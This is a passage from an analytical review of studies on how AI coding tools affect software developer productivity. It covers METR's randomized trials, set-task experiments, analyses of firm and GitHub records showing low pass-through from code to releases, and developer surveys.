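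The researchers accept the objection that the setting was unusual, and *On METR's AI Coding RCT* quotes Becker calling it "weird". Few programmers work mainly on code they have known for five years, and AI has less to offer someone who already knows which file to change. Strict review standards also reduce AI's benefit, since developers had to bring its code up to the project's standard before submitting it. But those standards make the comparison cleaner, because in a project that accepts careless code, a time saving might just reflect worse work.

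Assigning AI task by task compares each developer with themselves, so differences in skill between people cannot distort the result. But it may have biased the result in another way, because developers knew which tasks allowed AI when they decided what to do next. If they saved the tasks without AI for times when they had more energy, AI would look worse than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

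The selection problem that undermined METR's repeat of the trial is a more serious worry. It did not come up during recruitment for the first trial, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again, because they did not want to give up AI on half their work. METR has since considered allowing each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or on none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and an effect of the same size would be harder to detect.

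Timings of single tasks are also weak evidence about the productivity of running several agents at once. The jsdom maintainer worked on one task at a time, but in July 2025 he thought it would be more productive to write detailed instructions for all nine of his AI-allowed tasks and have agents work on them in parallel. If one agent then got stuck for half an hour, he would lose little time, because he could review another agent's work while he waited.

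### What the authors did and did not claim

Becker and colleagues claim that early-2025 AI slowed down experienced open-source developers with moderate AI experience on real tasks in large projects they knew very well. They list six things for which they provide no evidence:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, since they don't claim that their participants are typical
- that AI fails to speed up people outside software development
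- that AI in the near future will fail to speed up developers in this same setting
- that there is no better way to use existing AI in this setting
- that developers with much more experience of AI would see no speedup
- that AI did not speed up these developers on any of their tasks

They also thought a large speedup might come soon. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but typically left out documentation, important tests or the required formatting.

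Much of the coverage was less careful. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* states in its headline that "they’re actually slowing developers down", although the article explains that METR had taken a single snapshot in one setting. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* states that the finding applies to all AI tools and that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor. The first claim goes well beyond the trial, and the second is backwards, since 44% had used Cursor. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, a post on a Bucknell University website, presents the trial as a lesson for technology executives who hope to replace their staff with AI, but a trial of sixteen developers using early-2025 tools on unusually familiar code can't support a conclusion that broad.

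The AI critic Marcus, in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, made a stronger argument when he contrasted the trial with anecdotes from employees of AI companies. The trial's best-supported result is the gap between how developers believed AI affected their speed and its measured effect.

When Timothy B. Lee recommended Newman's *Not So Fast* (2025) to his readers, he made the same conversion error as Demirer and colleagues and reported a 19% fall in productivity. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they use "slowdown" loosely, to mean a percentage increase in time rather than a decrease in speed.

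## Randomized trials of coding agents since late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how newer tools affected developers. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers, many of whom no longer wanted to work without AI. This made it much harder to run a trial that sometimes forbids AI. Other researchers have since tested AI on assigned tasks, which gives them more control over who uses AI and on what, but these tasks are less like ordinary work.

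### METR's second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again randomly decided for each task whether developers could use AI, but it cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50.

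| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new estimates are consistent with no effect. The intervals in the table correspond to multipliers from 0.92 to 1.18 for the new developers and from 0.92 to 1.61 for the returning ones. A forecaster who treats the two point estimates, 1.04 and 1.22, as the limits of the plausible range would therefore understate the uncertainty. The estimates are also only about one standard error apart, so the returning developers may not have gained more than the new ones.

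If these are 95% intervals, weighting the two groups by their precision gives a combined time saving of about 6%, with an interval from 16% less time to 5% more. This estimate is about 2.4 standard errors from the first trial's 19% slowdown. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI's effect improved during 2025 than that AI had started to save time. Better tools may not explain the whole improvement, because the pay and most of the participants also changed.

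METR thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants. It considers its own data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

### Which way each problem pushes the estimate

Withheld tasks are the clearest source of bias. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks, but METR did not publish the share of tasks withheld. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Omitting such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

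Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. If they are the ones who gain most from it, their absence also pushes the estimate down. Their refusal doesn't establish that, because developers may want to use AI without being faster with it. In the first trial, most developers kept using Cursor afterwards even though AI had slowed the group down. One developer from that trial was torn about returning because they "really like using AI", which could reflect enjoyment as much as speed. Withheld tasks are stronger evidence of bias, because developers in the first trial had a fair sense of which tasks AI would help with most.

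The pay cut probably made both kinds of selection worse. It also makes the results harder to compare with those of the first trial, since some developers who would have accepted a ban on AI for $150 an hour may have refused it for $50.

Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish them when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers tended to abandon the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining no-AI tasks were unusually quick, which again makes AI look worse. Abandoning tasks for unrelated reasons would only make the estimate less precise.

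Running several agents at once could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, it takes 15 minutes of attention and 45 minutes of waiting, which the developer spends on other work. If the developer reports the full hour, AI appears to give no speedup. Reporting 15 minutes gives a speed multiplier of 4, but leaves out any time lost switching between tasks. METR's participants found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

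The quality of the finished work also differed. With AI, some developers wrote a different amount of documentation or tests, or produced code they judged better or worse, so this bias could also go either way.

METR seems right that its estimate is probably a lower bound, because the largest known problems bias it downward. But errors in recording time, lower-quality work, or chance could have made it too high.

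### How large the bias could be

Withheld tasks can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers have work that would take 100 hours without AI. They submit 70 hours of it to a trial, and AI makes them 1.04 times as fast on that work. They withhold the other 30 hours, on which AI makes them three times as fast. The trial's measured multiplier is 1.04. With AI, however, the submitted work takes about 67 hours and the withheld work takes 10, so the multiplier for all the work is 100/77, or about 1.29.

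In this example, even if AI did the withheld work instantly, the total would still be 67 hours, which limits the multiplier to about 1.49. For the true multiplier to reach 2 among developers who stayed in the trial, they would have to withhold at least 48 of the 100 hours. Developers missing from the trial could raise the average further.

METR thinks the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That argument is weaker if the withheld tasks are long. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and one that takes 20. AI would speed up the short tasks by a factor of 1.04 and the long one by a factor of 10. If the developer withheld only the long task, that would be one task in ten but more than half of the hours needed without AI. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the time from 38 hours to about 19, a multiplier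 of nearly 2.

A regression like METR's would miss much of that gain even if the developer had submitted the long task. It averages the logarithms of task times, which gives a two-hour task as much weight as a 20-hour one, so the estimated multiplier would be only about 1.3. But a developer without AI might never have spent 20 hours on that job, in which case counting all 20 hours as saved overstates what AI added.

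The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to look for signs of such large gains among the tasks that developers did submit. TFD estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted before random assignment that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This fits the idea that developers can recognize the tasks that suit AI, though TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference.

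TFD also used a mixed-effects model to estimate a separate effect for each developer. This kind of model pulls individual estimates toward the average to allow for noise. The largest estimated time saving was 25%, or a speed multiplier of 1.33.

To roughly estimate the bias, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest observed gains. This raised the estimated time saving from 6% to about 20%, a 1.25x speedup. TFD deliberately erred toward high values and doesn't present this as a best guess.

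The calculation shows that ordinary variation within the sample isn't enough to turn a 6% saving into a doubling of speed. The true effect could be much larger only if the missing tasks are unlike the submitted ones, which they may well be, since developers withheld them for that reason. The one-hour threshold is also a poor way to find similar tasks, because it includes a job that AI shortens from ten hours to nine but excludes one that AI shortens from 50 minutes to five. The reanalysis makes a moderate bias plausible but doesn't rule out a large one.

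### Designs that avoid the problem

METR is considering several ways to reduce selection, each of which gives something up.

A short, intensive trial with higher pay might attract developers who refuse to give up AI for months, and could make it easier to check that they follow the rules. But a developer who can't use AI this week may put off tasks that suit AI until next week, so choice of tasks could still bias the result. A short trial also can't measure whether AI-written code becomes harder to maintain later.

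When researchers give everyone the same tasks, developers can't keep some tasks out of the study, though they can still refuse to take part. But the result then depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose, and these usually involve code the participants have never seen.

Randomizing AI access by developer instead of by task would lead developers to withhold fewer tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. This design also suits coding agents better, because developers can reorganize their week around agents and researchers can count each developer's output instead of timing each task.

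Comparing different people can make a trial much less precise. Suppose a trial splits 57 developers into two groups, and their normal speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The margin of error on AI's effect is then about 0.26 on that scale, too wide to distinguish a multiplier of 1.2 from no effect. Measuring everyone's speed beforehand would help, but a precise estimate would still need many more people.

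METR also plans to study activity records, use more carefully designed surveys and test agents working alone. These methods don't require persuading developers to give up AI, but they don't provide a direct randomized comparison.

### Set-task trials

Two small trials in 2026 gave people set tasks mainly to study how AI affects learning and understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. It could see their code and write complete solutions, but it was not an agent that could edit and test a project by itself. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

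The AI group was not significantly faster (p = 0.391), and it scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average, while four who kept asking it to find or check errors averaged 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may be due as much to the people as to how they used it.

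The time comparison may understate AI's benefit. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time, so their full completion times are unknown. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster (p = 0.033). Recordings showed that control participants had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to the new library, so the researchers added syntax hints before the main trial. The hints made sense for a study of learning, but they may have reduced AI's measured advantage, because syntax problems are a normal part of programming and AI is good at fixing them.

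Enforcing the ban on AI was difficult too. In the first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, and about 25% did so in the second despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Such cheating makes AI's measured effect smaller. For example, if AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 40 and a third of the control group uses it, the control average falls to about 53 minutes, so the measured time saving is 25% instead of 33%.

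In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave the control group a deliberately limited chatbot instead of banning AI. It could not see a participant's code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The other group used Aider, an agent that edits code directly, with GPT-4.1. The 54 computer science students who passed the attention checks had up to 50 minutes to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe.

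The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code less well. When they then had to extend the game with only the limited chatbot, they did little better than the other group. Among students whose first version was equally complete, those who had used the agent did worse. A company that lets its engineers keep their agents would not lose the gain this way. But engineers need to understand the code to review an agent's work, so their time savings could shrink as a project grows.

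The comparison measures how much an agent improves productivity over a weak chatbot, not over unassisted work. If the chatbot also helped, the agent's gain over unassisted work would be larger than the measured gain. For modeling a laboratory where everyone already uses AI, though, the gain from moving to a better tool may be more useful.

The choice of task can reverse the result. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 76 participants had 25 minutes for Python or Java tasks involving programming interfaces and databases. Those with AI were more likely to complete every subtask, and all ten people who solved everything correctly had used AI. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company spent two days on robotics work and finished 4 of 21 tasks with an agent and 14 of 21 without AI. On the second day they had less trouble with the agent's errors and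 more with explaining the task to it. The robotics comparison is too small for a general estimate, but it is a reason not to assume that agents help with all specialized engineering.

### A one-day trial with thousands of employees

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) is a much larger trial at an Indian IT services firm, registered in August 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. Some participants get no AI, some get GitHub Copilot with only Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, and some can also choose the larger Sonnet and Opus models. Everyone has two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The registration contains no results.

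The design deals with several of METR's problems. The firm removed participants' existing AI tools without warning, and participants learn which tools they have only when they first log in, so they can't skip the study to avoid working without AI. The tasks come from an internal application whose code has never been online, so the models cannot have memorized it. The researchers also have the models attempt every task alone, to check whether people working with AI do better than the AI by itself.

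But the choice of tasks introduces a bias similar to the one in METR's trial. Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the strongest model, working from the written assignment, solved on its first attempt. AI could save a programmer nearly all the time those tasks take, so the trial probably understates the gain on a normal mix of work. Removing them makes sense for the study's main question, which is what kinds of human expertise matter when people work with AI.

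The main outcome is the share of points a participant earns for code that passes hidden tests, and it can't be converted directly into a speed multiplier. A rise from 40% to 60% of the points is not necessarily a 1.5-fold gain in speed, because the remaining points may be harder to earn and nobody can score above 100%. Non-coders, such as sales staff, all receive AI, and the researchers assume that they would have scored zero without it. A modeler should therefore use only the results for developers and technical experts, 849 of whom work without AI.

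None of these trials measures research productivity. Anthropic is running a randomized experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, as part of a study that began with a survey of 1,260 researchers in early 2026. The results, which Anthropic has promised to publish, should be more informative about research than those of a programming test, although social scientists' projects rarely depend on large computing experiments like those at AI laboratories.

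## What company and GitHub records show about output

Developers' reluctance to give up AI is less of a problem for researchers who study records of ordinary work. Companies and the code-hosting site GitHub log every commit and pull request, so researchers can follow thousands of people before and after they start using a tool. They can also use the records to estimate pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage, such as writing code, that reaches a later one, such as released software. Pass-through appears to be low so far. But nobody assigned these tools at random, so every estimate depends on a suitable comparison group.

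### Inferring cause without a lottery

Most of these studies rely on staggered adoption. Firms or developers start using a tool at different times, and researchers compare those that have started with those that haven't yet. This is a form of difference-in-differences, so it also assumes parallel trends. Later adopters are often a better comparison group than those that never adopt, because they eventually wanted the tool too.

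The method goes wrong if it uses earlier adopters as the comparison group. Suppose firm A adopts an agent in January, and its output is 10% above the original level by June and 30% above it by December. Firm B adopts in July and gains 10% by December. From June to December, A gains 20 points and B gains 10, so comparing them makes it look as if the agent reduced B's output by 10 points. Newer statistical methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with firms that have not adopted yet or never do.

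None of these methods help if the reason for adopting a tool also changes the outcome. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* reports that in the month developers first used Claude Code, they worked in 2.5 more programming languages than their previous average of 0.9. But a developer who decides to write an app in Rust may install Claude Code because they don't know Rust. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded commits co-authored by Claude, so they weren't only counting the agent's own work. However, a developer who had just started an unfamiliar project could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore call their results associations, not settled causal effects.

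### More code and longer reviews at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and cover coding, meetings, AI use and tasks in project-management systems such as Jira. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted later or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which plausibly has little to do with a firm's growth. This argument is more convincing for firms that adopted a few months apart than for firms that never adopted.

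The August 2026 version of the paper gives these estimates:

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but only the effect on commits is significant for assistants. The estimates cover everyone at adopting firms, including engineers who rarely used the tool, so the gain for regular users was probably larger.

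Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which are tasks whose code the firm has put into use, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. If pull requests rose by 23%, at most about half of that gain reached finished work, and possibly none did. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that firms were not completing larger issues instead of more of them.

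Firms could also have used the gain to employ fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, and they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that produced the same output with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%, so flat output doesn't quite show that productivity was flat.

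Code review seems to explain why more coding did not lead to much more finished work. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects how much code engineers produce and its quality. More code means more reviews, and lower quality can make each review take longer.

Longer reviews can reduce a team's output even when AI speeds up writing code. In a hypothetical team, each change takes 3.5 hours to write and 30 minutes to review, so 400 hours of work a week produce 100 changes. AI makes writing 1.23 times as fast, cutting it to about 2.85 hours per change, but each review now takes 36 minutes. If the team keeps spending 50 hours a week on review, it can finish only 83 changes. If engineers spend some of the time they save on reviewing, the team finishes 116.

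When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the paper, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The later finding that more changes need revision doesn't necessarily contradict this. Reviewers may be catching the additional problems before the code goes into use, though the time this takes reduces the net benefit of using agents.

### Six stages of work on GitHub

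Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use. They measured the effect of AI at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions of software for others to use). Their preferred estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because people experiment heavily at first. In the first week with an agent, developers' own commits rose by 259%, but the long-run increase was 109%.

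IT Brew reported that the paper found a 20% increase in releases, while MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported 30%. Both figures appear in the May 2026 version of the paper, where 20% is the effect of synchronous agents alone and 30% also includes the 10% effect of code completion. Asynchronous agents can't publish releases, so they add nothing to the 30%.

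The combined figures are sums of separate estimates. Commits rose by 36% with code completion, 109% with synchronous agents and 34% with asynchronous agents, for a total of about 180%. The completion estimate comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues did not observe one group moving from no AI to all three tools. If the agents' percentage gains applied to the level already raised by completion, commits would be about 3.3 times the original level instead of 2.8. For releases, the difference is small: adding gives 31% and compounding gives 33%.

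These averages also give every developer equal weight, however much they produce. In an example from the paper, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total output rises by only about 11%. The most active quarter of developers in the study gained 21%, 62% and 7% from the three generations of tools, or 90% in total, which is half the headline figure. The gain in a laboratory of busy engineers would probably be closer to this lower figure.

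Some of the measured gain from AI coding tools could come from developers adopting a tool just as they get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at coding tools without AI. They found that people who subscribed to GitHub Pro had an early burst of activity but no lasting gain, while people who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, ended up with 23% more commits. Even if that whole 23% is bias, most of the 109% gain from synchronous agents remains.

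The release figures are weaker evidence than the commit figures. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues had to drop everyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. This left only about 7% of the Codex adopters from the commit analysis and excluded people whom AI helped to publish for the first time. Developers who publish monthly may also put more into each release without publishing more often. Both problems could make the gain in finished software look too small.

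The effect on releases also varied by tool. Claude Code adopters published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Codex and GitHub's synchronous agent were close to zero. The pooled 20% includes adopters of GitHub's asynchronous agent, for whom the paper gives no separate release estimate.

### A formula for the shrinking gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people must do some work at every stage to turn the previous stage's output into something larger. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the output of the next stage rises by this factor:

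$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

θ is roughly the percentage increase in a stage's output when the previous stage produces 1% more. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort at this one. A low σ means that more code is of little use unless people also do more work on it.

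Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the results for code completion, which only helps with writing code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Code completion multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With A = 3.28, the formula gives a 54% increase in files changed, compared with a measured 51%. Applying the formula four more times, once for each later stage, gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with a measured 10%.

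With these values, unlimited code would also raise releases by only about 9%, because the later stages would limit how much could be released. Code completion had therefore already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster code writing alone. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which is more than faster code writing alone could achieve. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping at later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests.

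That explanation is plausible, but they call the model highly stylized. It uses the same θ and σ at every stage and assumes people don't move time from writing code to later stages, although the invented team could. The elasticity of 0.25 describes how code combines with human effort in making software, so a modeler shouldn't use it as the elasticity between research labor and experiment compute in a research production function.

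### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more software reached users. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month before agents spread, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. New Chrome extensions also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such acceleration.

Total use of new software did not rise. The researchers added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

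Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users, and they rule out better matching between apps and users as a hidden benefit. The second conclusion seems too strong. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps rose by more than half, the number reaching ten ratings increased. Total use may also stay flat because people have limited time, even if they are switching to apps they prefer. For a model of AI research, app downloads matter less than releases, since a laboratory doesn't need the public to discover its internal tools.

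### Microsoft's command-line agents

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers use by typing instructions in a text terminal. Microsoft's engineers had used other versions of Copilot for years, including an agent in the code editor, so the study estimates the gain over those tools rather than over working without AI.

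The researchers followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026. They built a synthetic control to estimate what these engineers would have produced without the tools. They split a sample of engineers who never used the tools into ten groups and found the combination of groups that best tracked the adopters' output over the previous 15 months. They then used that combination to predict the adopters' output through April. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

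As a check, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so the method didn't find a large gain where there was none. The test would not detect a problem that began in January, such as early adopters moving to busier projects just as they started using the tools.

The gain showed no clear sign of fading. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects, found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that better tools may explain why their result differs. They also note that the Cursor study averaged over projects, and the later adopters among them may have been less keen.

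In a separate analysis, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. This method avoids comparing different people, but an engineer's weeks also differ from each other. An engineer who spends most of a week in meetings will probably write less code and use the agent less, even if the agent has no effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

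Comparisons between tools are even harder to interpret. At Microsoft, output rose by 25% in weeks when developers used Copilot CLI and by 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, adopters of Claude Code increased their commits by 199% and adopters of GitHub's synchronous agent by 43%. The products and measures are not identical, but the opposite rankings suggest that the results depend heavily on who adopts a tool and what they work on. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

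### Open-source projects that already used AI

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* reports less favorable results for projects that added agents to existing AI tools. It compares 401 open-source projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool with 117 that already used an AI code editor. In the first group, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. In the second, commits rose by 3% and added lines fell by 6%, and neither change was statistically significant.

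The contrast is probably real, since the two estimates for commits are about 2.7 standard errors apart. But the 95% interval for projects with earlier AI tools runs from 14% fewer commits to 23% more, so a useful gain is still possible for them. These projects were also more popular and received more pull requests, which the researchers suggest limited how quickly they could merge an agent's work. A modeler therefore can't attribute the whole difference to earlier AI use.

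The selection of projects could bias the results upward. The researchers included only adopters with at least ten pull requests by agents, which excludes projects that tried an agent and soon gave up.

Code also became more complex in both groups, by 35% in the projects new to AI and 43% in those with earlier AI tools. If complex code slows later work, a gain in commits overstates the lasting benefit. But complexity in the second group was already significantly elevated two months before the projects adopted agents, so agents can't have caused the whole increase. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

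### Mandates and company counts of AI code

In July 2026, He and colleagues reported a much larger gain than Microsoft's. They studied 802 developers at a firm with a "2x" mandate and found 2.09 times as many pull requests per active developer. This figure is hard to interpret because the mandate gave developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests or work longer hours. It also depends on who counts as active. The figure may still reflect a large real gain, but it is weak evidence that AI doubled the value of each hour of work.

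AI companies usually measure an even earlier stage of the process. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code per engineer per day. In Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers, synchronous agents multiplied changed lines by about 8.4, while releases rose by 20%. Anthropic's engineers may well turn more of their code into useful work than these developers do, but their output could still have risen much less than eightfold.

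Lines of code are a poor measure of labor partly because AI often writes wordy code, and an engineer who simplifies a program may shorten it. A few people can also dominate an average. Before they adopted code completion, the developers in Demirer and colleagues' sample changed about 42,000 lines a week on average, but the median developer changed about 2,200.

Wordy code inflates line counts more directly than commit counts, though commits also vary in size. Demirer and colleagues point out that lines per commit did not fall, which they take as evidence that developers were not splitting their work into smaller commits. This isn't fully convincing, since wordier code could keep lines per commit from falling even if each commit contained less work.

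Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes, which is even harder to convert into labor. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day continues to do so while an agent adds 400 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is then 80% and the number of lines has risen fivefold, but the value of the engineer's output may have risen only slightly. The share also doesn't account for the time the engineer spends instructing the agent and checking its work.

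The share also depends on how people label their work. By early 2026, Claude Code had signed or authored more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues think this almost certainly undercounts AI-assisted work, because developers often commit AI-written code under their own names and also use other tools.

### Bottlenecks or slow adjustment

The table gives Demirer and colleagues' GitHub estimates and Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents at 718 firms. The GitHub figures cover people who adopted a tool, while the company figures average over whole firms, so the figures are best compared within each column.

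| Stage | Code completion, GitHub | Synchronous agents, GitHub | Asynchronous agents, GitHub | All three combined, GitHub | Agents, 718 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× | +30% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× | not reported |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× | +20% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× | +23% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× | not reported |
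| Company tasks finished | not measured | not measured | not measured | not measured | no clear change, at most +12% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× | not reported |

One reading is that people are a bottleneck. Agents produce more code, but someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. The longer reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied are direct evidence for this. If those limits persist, even much better code generation will add little to finished software, and a modeler who uses the gain in commits or lines of code will greatly overstate AI's contribution.

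The other interpretation is that companies and developers are still adjusting. Demirer and colleagues' data on coding activity end in March 2026, about a year after agents became widely available, and the effect on releases grew gradually after adoption. Firms can move engineers from writing code to reviewing it, which would relieve the bottleneck even if AI didn't improve. Agents are also taking on later stages of the work. Asynchronous agents increased pull requests more than commits because they can submit pull requests on their own.

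Better models may also raise pass-through. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The timing suggests that the new model, rather than practice, caused the increase, but the paper has no matching data for releases.

Both readings are probably partly right, since a bottleneck can be real and still ease over time. The current ratio of code to releases reasonably describes 2025 and early 2026, but a modeler has little basis for holding it fixed in a forecast.

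## What engineers report, and what transcripts of their work suggest

Company and GitHub records show how much people produced with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken them without it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. Surveys are cheap, can cover tools that are only weeks old, and are easy to run inside AI companies. In a newer method, a language model reads a record of the work and estimates the unaided time. Both methods depend on estimating how long work would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial did badly.

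### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders or managers (48). On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for 7 months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed and three about the value of their work, because a tool can save a lot of time on things that matter little. For the first two value questions, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was about a fraction of the value they produced, and METR designed it so that the reciprocal of the answer should roughly match the number of months.

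The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the value questions. The question about copies is the most useful for a model of AI research because it comes closest to measuring a labor-equivalent multiplier. METR expected higher answers to it than to the question about months, because several people sharing one person's job lose time coordinating, but the answers weren't clearly higher. Answers to the months and fraction questions should have agreed but differed noticeably. Respondents probably had a general sense of how much AI helped them rather than a number they could reliably convert between units, so a modeler shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1.4x and 2x.

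People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups reported larger gains in value, as did users of Claude Code and Codex. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff gave more accurate answers because they knew about the perception gap in the 2025 trial. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

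METR also examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that METR doubted current agents could achieve. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It knew too little about the last two to judge. A few inflated answers can raise a mean a lot while hardly affecting the median.

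The sample may also be unrepresentative. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Respondents may have thought unusually hard about AI or held unusual views on it. METR dropped 10 of the original 359 responses for inconsistent or impossible answers. The remaining answers were fairly consistent with each other, so people probably reported what they believed, but those beliefs may still be inaccurate.

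In response to a question meant to measure the value of AI indirectly, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to guess the salaries and partly because employers get most of the benefit when their staff produce more.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

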